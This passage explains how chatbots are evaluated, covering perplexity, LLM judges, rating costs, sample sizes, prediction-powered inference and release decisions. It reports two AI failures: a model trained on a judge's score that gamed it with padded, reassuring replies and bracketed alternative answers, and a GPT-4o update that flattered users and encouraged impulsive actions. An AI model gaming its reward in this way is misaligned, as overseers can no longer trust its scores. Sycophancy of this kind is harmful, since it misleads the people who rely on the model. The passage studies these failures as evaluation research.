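Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the chatbot's original ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects the small model's errors. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this decline. Meena's replies had also got worse when the program chose the most probable one from too many candidates.

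Gandhi and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with an LLM judge and human raters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to write the next turn in everyday conversations between two people. In one condition, the model's reward came from a judge that scored how closely its reply matched the person's real reply in meaning and completeness. In the other, training raised the probability of the real reply, which is the same as lowering perplexity.

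Each condition also had a version in which the model wrote out some reasoning before replying. This complicates training on probability, because the probability of the real reply y to a conversation x now depends on the reasoning z that the model happens to sample. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximised a lower bound:

$$\ln p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\ln p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

In practice, the model earned a reward for reasoning that made the real reply more probable.

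Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply in each pair. A win rate of 50% means the model's replies did as well as the real ones. The perplexities below are correct only if the published log-probabilities are averages per token.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Perplexity | Win rate against real replies (%) |
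|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −3.56 | 35 | 36.5 |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 81 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | about 27,000 | 0 |
| Probability of real replies | −1.72 | 5.6 | 47.25 |
| Probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 3.5 | 49.75 |

The judge's score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But the models trained on that score won no comparisons with real replies. They had learned to write long replies full of reassurance, needless questions and repetition of what the other speaker had said. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, which made a match more likely. Filters stopped the simpler tricks, but when the team added a reward based on length, the model learned new ones.

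Training on the probability of real replies improved both perplexity and human preference. The two versions scored 47.25% and 49.75%, a gap small enough to be due to chance, but both did clearly better than the models trained on the judge's score.

The judge had looked reasonable before training. It was another copy of the small Qwen model, and its scores for meaning and completeness correlated with Claude Opus 4.5's at above 0.5 on 100 replies. Claude's scores for those qualities had correlated with people's at above 0.5. These checks used replies from before training, so they contained few of the tricks the model later learned. The same tricks worked less well on Claude, which the team had not used for training because of the cost. A stronger judge might therefore have stayed reliable for longer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would eventually have failed too.

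Perplexity also suited the task, because the aim was to reply as a person would. Developers want an assistant to give better answers than people typically do, so they need another signal of quality, from raters, a reward model or a judge.

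## What evaluation costs and when a cheap metric can stand in

A single label usually costs far less from an LLM judge than from a person. But the saving is much smaller, and sometimes zero, when a developer needs an estimate accurate enough to choose between two good chatbots.

### The price of one comparison

Comparing two chatbots on the 1,477 prepared prompts from the Meena experiment takes 2,954 labels if each reply gets one label for whether it makes sense. The table gives an estimated cost based on prices in recent papers.

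| Method | Price per label | Price of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | under $0.10 |
| LLM judge, low-priced models | $0.0004 to $0.004 | $1 to $12 |
| LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra | $0.017 | $50 |
| LLM judge, GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | $1,060 |
| Crowd workers | $0.08 to $0.20 | $245 to $590 |
| Lawyers | about $16 | $47,000 |

The perplexity figure assumes 100 tokens per conversation and $0.25 per million tokens, the upper price that *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives for a model running on a researcher's own hardware. The same paper estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each. Three labels from its crowd workers cost £0.41, so one label from an expensive model can cost more than one from a person.

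*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-priced LLM judges, which cost about $2 to $20 for 5,003 verdicts and took 14 to 105 minutes. It also tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev cost six cents, took 29 seconds, and was clearly less accurate than an LLM judge in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

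The lower price for crowd workers comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which paid $0.083 per label for TikTok comments. The higher price, and the price for GPT-6 Astra, come from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which assumes one minute per rating at $12 an hour. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from 51 lawyers and valued them at $48,500. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on each judgement, so rating a short chatbot reply would cost less. Even so, one minute of an oncologist's time costs about $8 at $500 an hour, the top rate cited in *Metric Match* (2026).

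The crowd prices also understate the cost if some of the work is unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers paid $40.98 per 100 examples, but that included answers they later discarded, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

Evaluating chatbots in live conversations takes longer than using prepared prompts. Smith and colleagues report that comparing two chatbots on one question took an average of 5.73 hours of crowd work when raters chose between two replies at every turn, and 6.03 hours when they compared whole conversations. Rating one chatbot at a time took 4.39 hours per chatbot, or 8.78 for two, but covered three questions at once. At $12 an hour, these comparisons cost between about $70 and $105.

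These evaluations were affordable partly because the samples were small. The whole-conversation method collected an average of 324 ratings per comparison, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%. When raters chose the chatbot they preferred, BlenderBot won 55% or 56% of such comparisons against its much smaller relative, so a real difference of that size could easily have gone undetected.

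### How many ratings a small difference needs

Better decoding raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 74%. Suppose a developer wants to detect a gain of the same size in sensibleness. If each rating is independent, the number needed for each chatbot is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares, 0.72 and 0.74. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is about 7,700 ratings per chatbot.

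Meena's live test guaranteed only about 700 ratings per chatbot. With 700 independent ratings each, the smallest difference a developer could reliably detect is between 6 and 7 percentage points. The live test is less sensitive than that because replies from the same conversation tend to be good or bad together. The number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so telling 72% from 82% takes only about 270 ratings per chatbot.

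The 7,385 labels per version on the prepared prompts would be almost enough if they were independent, but the five labels on each reply partly repeat each other. Given the agreement Meena's raters reached on sensibleness (an alpha of 0.42), the labels carry about as much information as 7,385 / (1 + 4 × 0.42), or roughly 2,750, independent ratings. That is enough to detect a gap of a little over 3 points. A developer gets a more precise average by having one person label each reply and spending the money on more replies. Giving both chatbots the same prompts also helps the comparison, because a hard prompt lowers both scores.

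At the crowd prices above, 7,700 ratings for each of two chatbots would cost about $1,300 to $3,100 and take raters around 260 hours in total, at a minute per rating. A low-priced LLM judge could label as many replies for $6 to $63, but collecting more verdicts would not remove a judge's bias toward longer replies.

### Correcting a metric with a few human ratings

A developer can remove this bias by having people rate a random sample of the replies that the metric has scored. Let ȳ be the average human rating on the n sampled replies, ḡₙ the metric's average on the same replies, and ḡ its average on the full set of N replies. The combined estimate is

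$$\hat\theta = \bar y - \lambda\,(\bar g_n - \bar g)$$

Suppose people find 72% of 100 sampled replies sensible. An LLM judge accepts 80% of those 100 but only 76% of all 10,000 replies. The sample was probably a little easier than the full set, so the human figure is probably a little too high. The correction subtracts a fraction λ of the 4-point gap between the judge's two averages. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls to 72 − 0.5 × 4, or 70%. If the judge accepts too many replies by the same percentage on both sets, the estimate isn't affected, because the error raises both averages equally and cancels out.

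When N is much larger than n, the variance of this estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\sigma_{yg} + \lambda^2\sigma_g^2\right)$$

where σ_y² and σ_g² are the variances of the ratings and the scores and σ_yg is their covariance. The variance is smallest at λ = σ_yg/σ_g², where it becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

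ρ is the response-level correlation between the metric's score and the human rating. Human ratings alone would have a variance of σ_y²/n, so the metric saves a share ρ² of the ratings. A correlation of 0.4 saves 16% and reduces the 7,700 ratings to about 6,500. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% and reduces them to about 1,500.

Ordinary perplexity can't be used this way because it doesn't score a chatbot's replies. Generative perplexity does, but if its correlation with human ratings were 0.13, as GPT-2 perplexity's was with ratings of English fluency, it would reduce the number of ratings needed by less than 2%.

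### What rater noise leaves of the saving

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, derived this estimator for language systems and proved that no unbiased method using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. They also separated the noise in human ratings from real differences in quality. If σ_f² is the variance in true quality, σ_a² is the variance from rater noise, and ρ_f is the metric's correlation with true quality, then

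$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_f^2(1-\rho_f^2)+\sigma_a^2\right), \qquad \text{saving} = \frac{\rho_f^2}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

Even a perfect metric saves at most 1/(1 + γ), which is the reliability of a single rating. For Meena's raters, this would be about 42% for sensibleness and 30% for specificity. The 81% saving is impossible with single sensibleness labels, because their noise keeps any metric's correlation with them below about 0.65.

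Chaganty and colleagues tested the estimator on 10,000 crowd judgements of summaries and answers to questions. It cut the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%, because the metrics were weak and, for most of the rating questions, the noise in the ratings was about as large as the real differences in quality. ROUGE, for example, correlated at 0.31 with the judgements of one question-answering system, because it gave low scores to many correct answers.

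They estimated that a perfect metric with the same raters would have reduced the number of ratings by a factor of 2.4 to 7.3, and noise-free raters with the same metrics by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Asking a better question can reduce the noise. When workers corrected a summary instead of scoring its overall quality, the noise relative to real differences fell from 1.00 to 0.36, but the price rose from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. By the formula, a developer would need about a third fewer judgements at nearly three times the price, so correcting summaries would cost more overall.

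LLM judges are much better than ROUGE, but they may not save many more human labels when those labels are noisy. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of people's choices between two chatbots' answers. If both sets of choices split about evenly, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13% of the human labels. People often disagree about which of two good answers is better, which probably explains part of the low agreement.

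The correlation also depends on which people do the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers, so the same scores would save 30% of the expert ratings and almost none of the crowd ratings. The experts had a second round in which they could see each other's ratings, so the difference may come from the procedure as well as from expertise.

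### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians now usually call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 *Science* paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. PPI extends the correction beyond averages to quantities such as regression coefficients, and it gives valid confidence intervals. The original version fixes λ at 1, so a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. A refinement called PPI++ estimates the best λ from the data.

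Prediction-powered inference (PPI) saves the fewest human labels on new models that may be better than the judge, which are the models developers most want help evaluating. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

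Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes/no questions right, and the judge also gets 90 right. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

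They also show why uncorrected verdicts can be unreliable even when the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is high. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so agreement alone guarantees a correct ranking only for models more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the ranking of two chatbots 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both. This is the worst case, but rankings do go wrong in practice. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models changed a lot. Better models lose points when they correctly answer questions that the judge gets wrong.

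*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a related problem in simulations. Significance tests run directly on a judge's scores can produce the most false positives when the judge agrees closely with people. For ratings on a numbered scale, the risk peaked at an agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90. On yes/no labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time in one case, instead of the intended 5%. The likely reason is that such a judge has little random noise, so even a slight preference for one system appears as a significant difference. PPI brought the rate back to about 5%, provided researchers chose the replies for human rating at random.

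For a finite number of replies, Arawjo gives the effective sample size, meaning how many human ratings the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Suppose Meena's 700 rated replies were a random sample of 7,700, and an automated judge scored all 7,700. If the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings, combining the two would give an estimate about as precise as 1,040 human ratings. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about as precise as 2,650. Matching the precision of 7,700 human ratings with only 700 would require a correlation above 0.95, even with unlimited judge scores.

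Arawjo recommends using a judge when its correlation with human ratings is at least about 0.63 (ρ² ≥ 0.4), where the simulations gave about 1.5 times as many effective ratings, and dropping it when the correlation is below about 0.45 (ρ² < 0.2). The judges of open-ended chat, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.68, would range from barely useful to worthwhile, and the judges of empathy in counselling sessions would fall below the lower threshold. Developers should also tune the judge's prompt on separate replies, because tuning it on the human sample makes its errors look smaller than they are.

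Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels for each chatbot, which is enough for the correction to work but too few for a precise estimate. With 30 labels and a true sensibleness of 72%, an estimate from human ratings alone has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

### Dividing a budget between people and a judge

The saving of ρ² assumes that the metric is free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what to do when both kinds of rating cost money. A cheap rater scores every reply, and an expensive one rates a random share p of them. For a fixed budget, the best share is

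$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}}}$$

Here c_g and c_h are the prices of a cheap and an expensive rating, Var(H) is the variance of the expensive ratings, and MSE is the average squared difference between the cheap and expensive ratings. If the MSE is close to or greater than Var(H), the whole budget should go to expensive ratings.

Raw yes/no verdicts can fail this condition easily. Meena's raters disagreed with each other about sensibleness 24% of the time. A judge that disagreed with them equally often would have an MSE of 0.24, while the variance of labels that are 72% "sensible" is only 0.20. Developers can fix this by calibrating the judge, which means replacing each verdict with the average human rating that goes with it. The MSE is then Var(H)(1 − ρ²). If c is the price of a judge's score as a fraction of the price of a human rating,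 the cost of reaching a given precision falls to

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\sqrt{c}\right)^2$$

times the cost with people alone. The table uses this formula. A judge that charges 0.4 cents against 20 cents for a person has a c of 2%.

| Correlation with human ratings | Saving if the metric is free | Saving if a score costs 2% of a rating | Share of replies people should rate |
|---|---|---|---|
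| 0.2 | 4% | none | all |
| 0.4 | 16% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 22% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 49% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 68% | 7% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.4 is hardly worth using even at one-fiftieth of the price, because it has to score so many replies to be useful. With the cheapest judges, scoring the extra replies uses up much less of the saving.

Developers often have people rate too few replies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and applies it to its own experiment, in which 5% of the examples had trusted labels and the best share would have been about 17%. The paper suggests comparing the percentage of the remaining uncertainty that comes from having few trusted labels with the percentage of the budget spent on them. If the first is larger, the developer should buy more trusted labels.

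Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived an active version, which sends a reply to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. On comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, it reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget, but the expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's choices. People are harder to predict, so the saving on human ratings would probably be smaller. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the improvements were smaller, and choosing which replies to send gained little over choosing at random.

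A more expensive language model is a poor substitute for a person in this scheme. Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades, in which a cheap decision model passes its least certain verdicts to an LLM judge. Even with ideal settings, the cascades were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas they would have done so 50% of the time if the errors were independent.

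Asking the same judge again likewise reduces the random variation in its scores but not its biases. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to spread a fixed number of queries across prompts when a judge's scores vary from run to run.

In public rankings, the choice of which two chatbots to show next depends on earlier votes. Most versions of PPI assume that it doesn't. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a version that stays valid when it does.

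### How developers have decided in practice

Many developers skip the correction and trust the metric. Gerhard-Young and colleagues relied on Google's correlation for their LED chatbot. They had few annotators, so people rated replies only in film conversations, and perplexity was the only evidence for the four other collections of conversations. The larger version of LED had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on Wikipedia topics and slightly higher perplexity on the other three, but nobody checked whether people would notice the differences.

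The team did use human evaluation to compare beam search with top-k sampling, a choice that perplexity can't inform. They also noticed that LED agreed with the user too often, which could make it less engaging. They attributed this to training conversations in which one speaker plays a sympathetic listener. A model that agrees often would predict such conversations well, so selecting for low perplexity on them may even favor this habit.

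Four years later, a much larger release failed in a similar way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

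OpenAI had tested the update on sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and had run safety checks. Experts had spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

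The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The A/B test relied on the same kind of user approval, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn it.

This case is weaker evidence for trusting experts over metrics in general. OpenAI's own account gives no figures for any of the tests and describes only one release, which went wrong. Testers may have had similar doubts about releases that turned out well, and we don't know how often. The A/B test also measured real people's reactions, so the failure can't be blamed on automatic scores alone. OpenAI's evidence came from users' immediate approval, and nobody had measured whether the replies were good for them.

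Since then, OpenAI has said that it will block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when the A/B results look good, and that it will give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million, so a mistake at this stage can reach many people.

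### Which decisions a metric can settle

Perplexity is enough for choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during pretraining, because the vocabulary and test text stay the same and the versions differ mainly in how long they have trained. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually close in quality, so a wrong choice does little harm, and later tests can still catch it. Perplexity is not a reliable guide during assistant fine-tuning, when it can get worse as the answers get better, as it did with LIMA. An LLM judge could be a cheaper way to choose a fine-tuned version than human raters, if the developer first checked its judgments against theirs.

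Changing the decoding rule doesn't change a model's perplexity, so comparing decoding rules requires human ratings at some point. A model judge can screen dozens of settings for a few dollars each, but settings that produce longer replies may win because the judge is biased toward length. If the best few settings differ in length, people should compare them, though human raters can have the same bias.

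A metric works well for flagging faults that a new version introduces. The developer runs the same prompts on every version and investigates when the score drops. Much of the judge's bias cancels because the two versions are similar, and a false alarm requires only a few human ratings to check. Jev's speed and price allow thousands of checks on each version. But a good score can't show that a version has no new faults, because a test covers only the faults it measures.

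To compare chatbots from different families, a developer needs human ratings of each. Their perplexities are not comparable if their vocabularies or post-training differ. A model judge may favour its own family and is least reliable when one of the chatbots is better than the judge. The combined estimator can reduce the number of human ratings needed, but the developer has to correct the judge separately for each chatbot, because a correction based on one chatbot's replies may be wrong for another's.

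A release needs human raters even if every metric is good, because nobody else reviews the decision before users do, and the replies may have changed in ways that the tests don't cover. For most chatbots, human ratings cost little compared with the harm from a bad release. The crowd ratings needed to detect a 2-point difference in sensibleness cost a few thousand dollars. Medical and legal products also need expert ratings, which are far more expensive, so a well-checked judge can save the most money there. A metric alone can justify holding a release back, for example when a model fails a safety test, because a mistake then causes only a delay.

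Once people have identified a fault, an automatic measure can check for it in more conversations than they could read. In a 2026 study quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.
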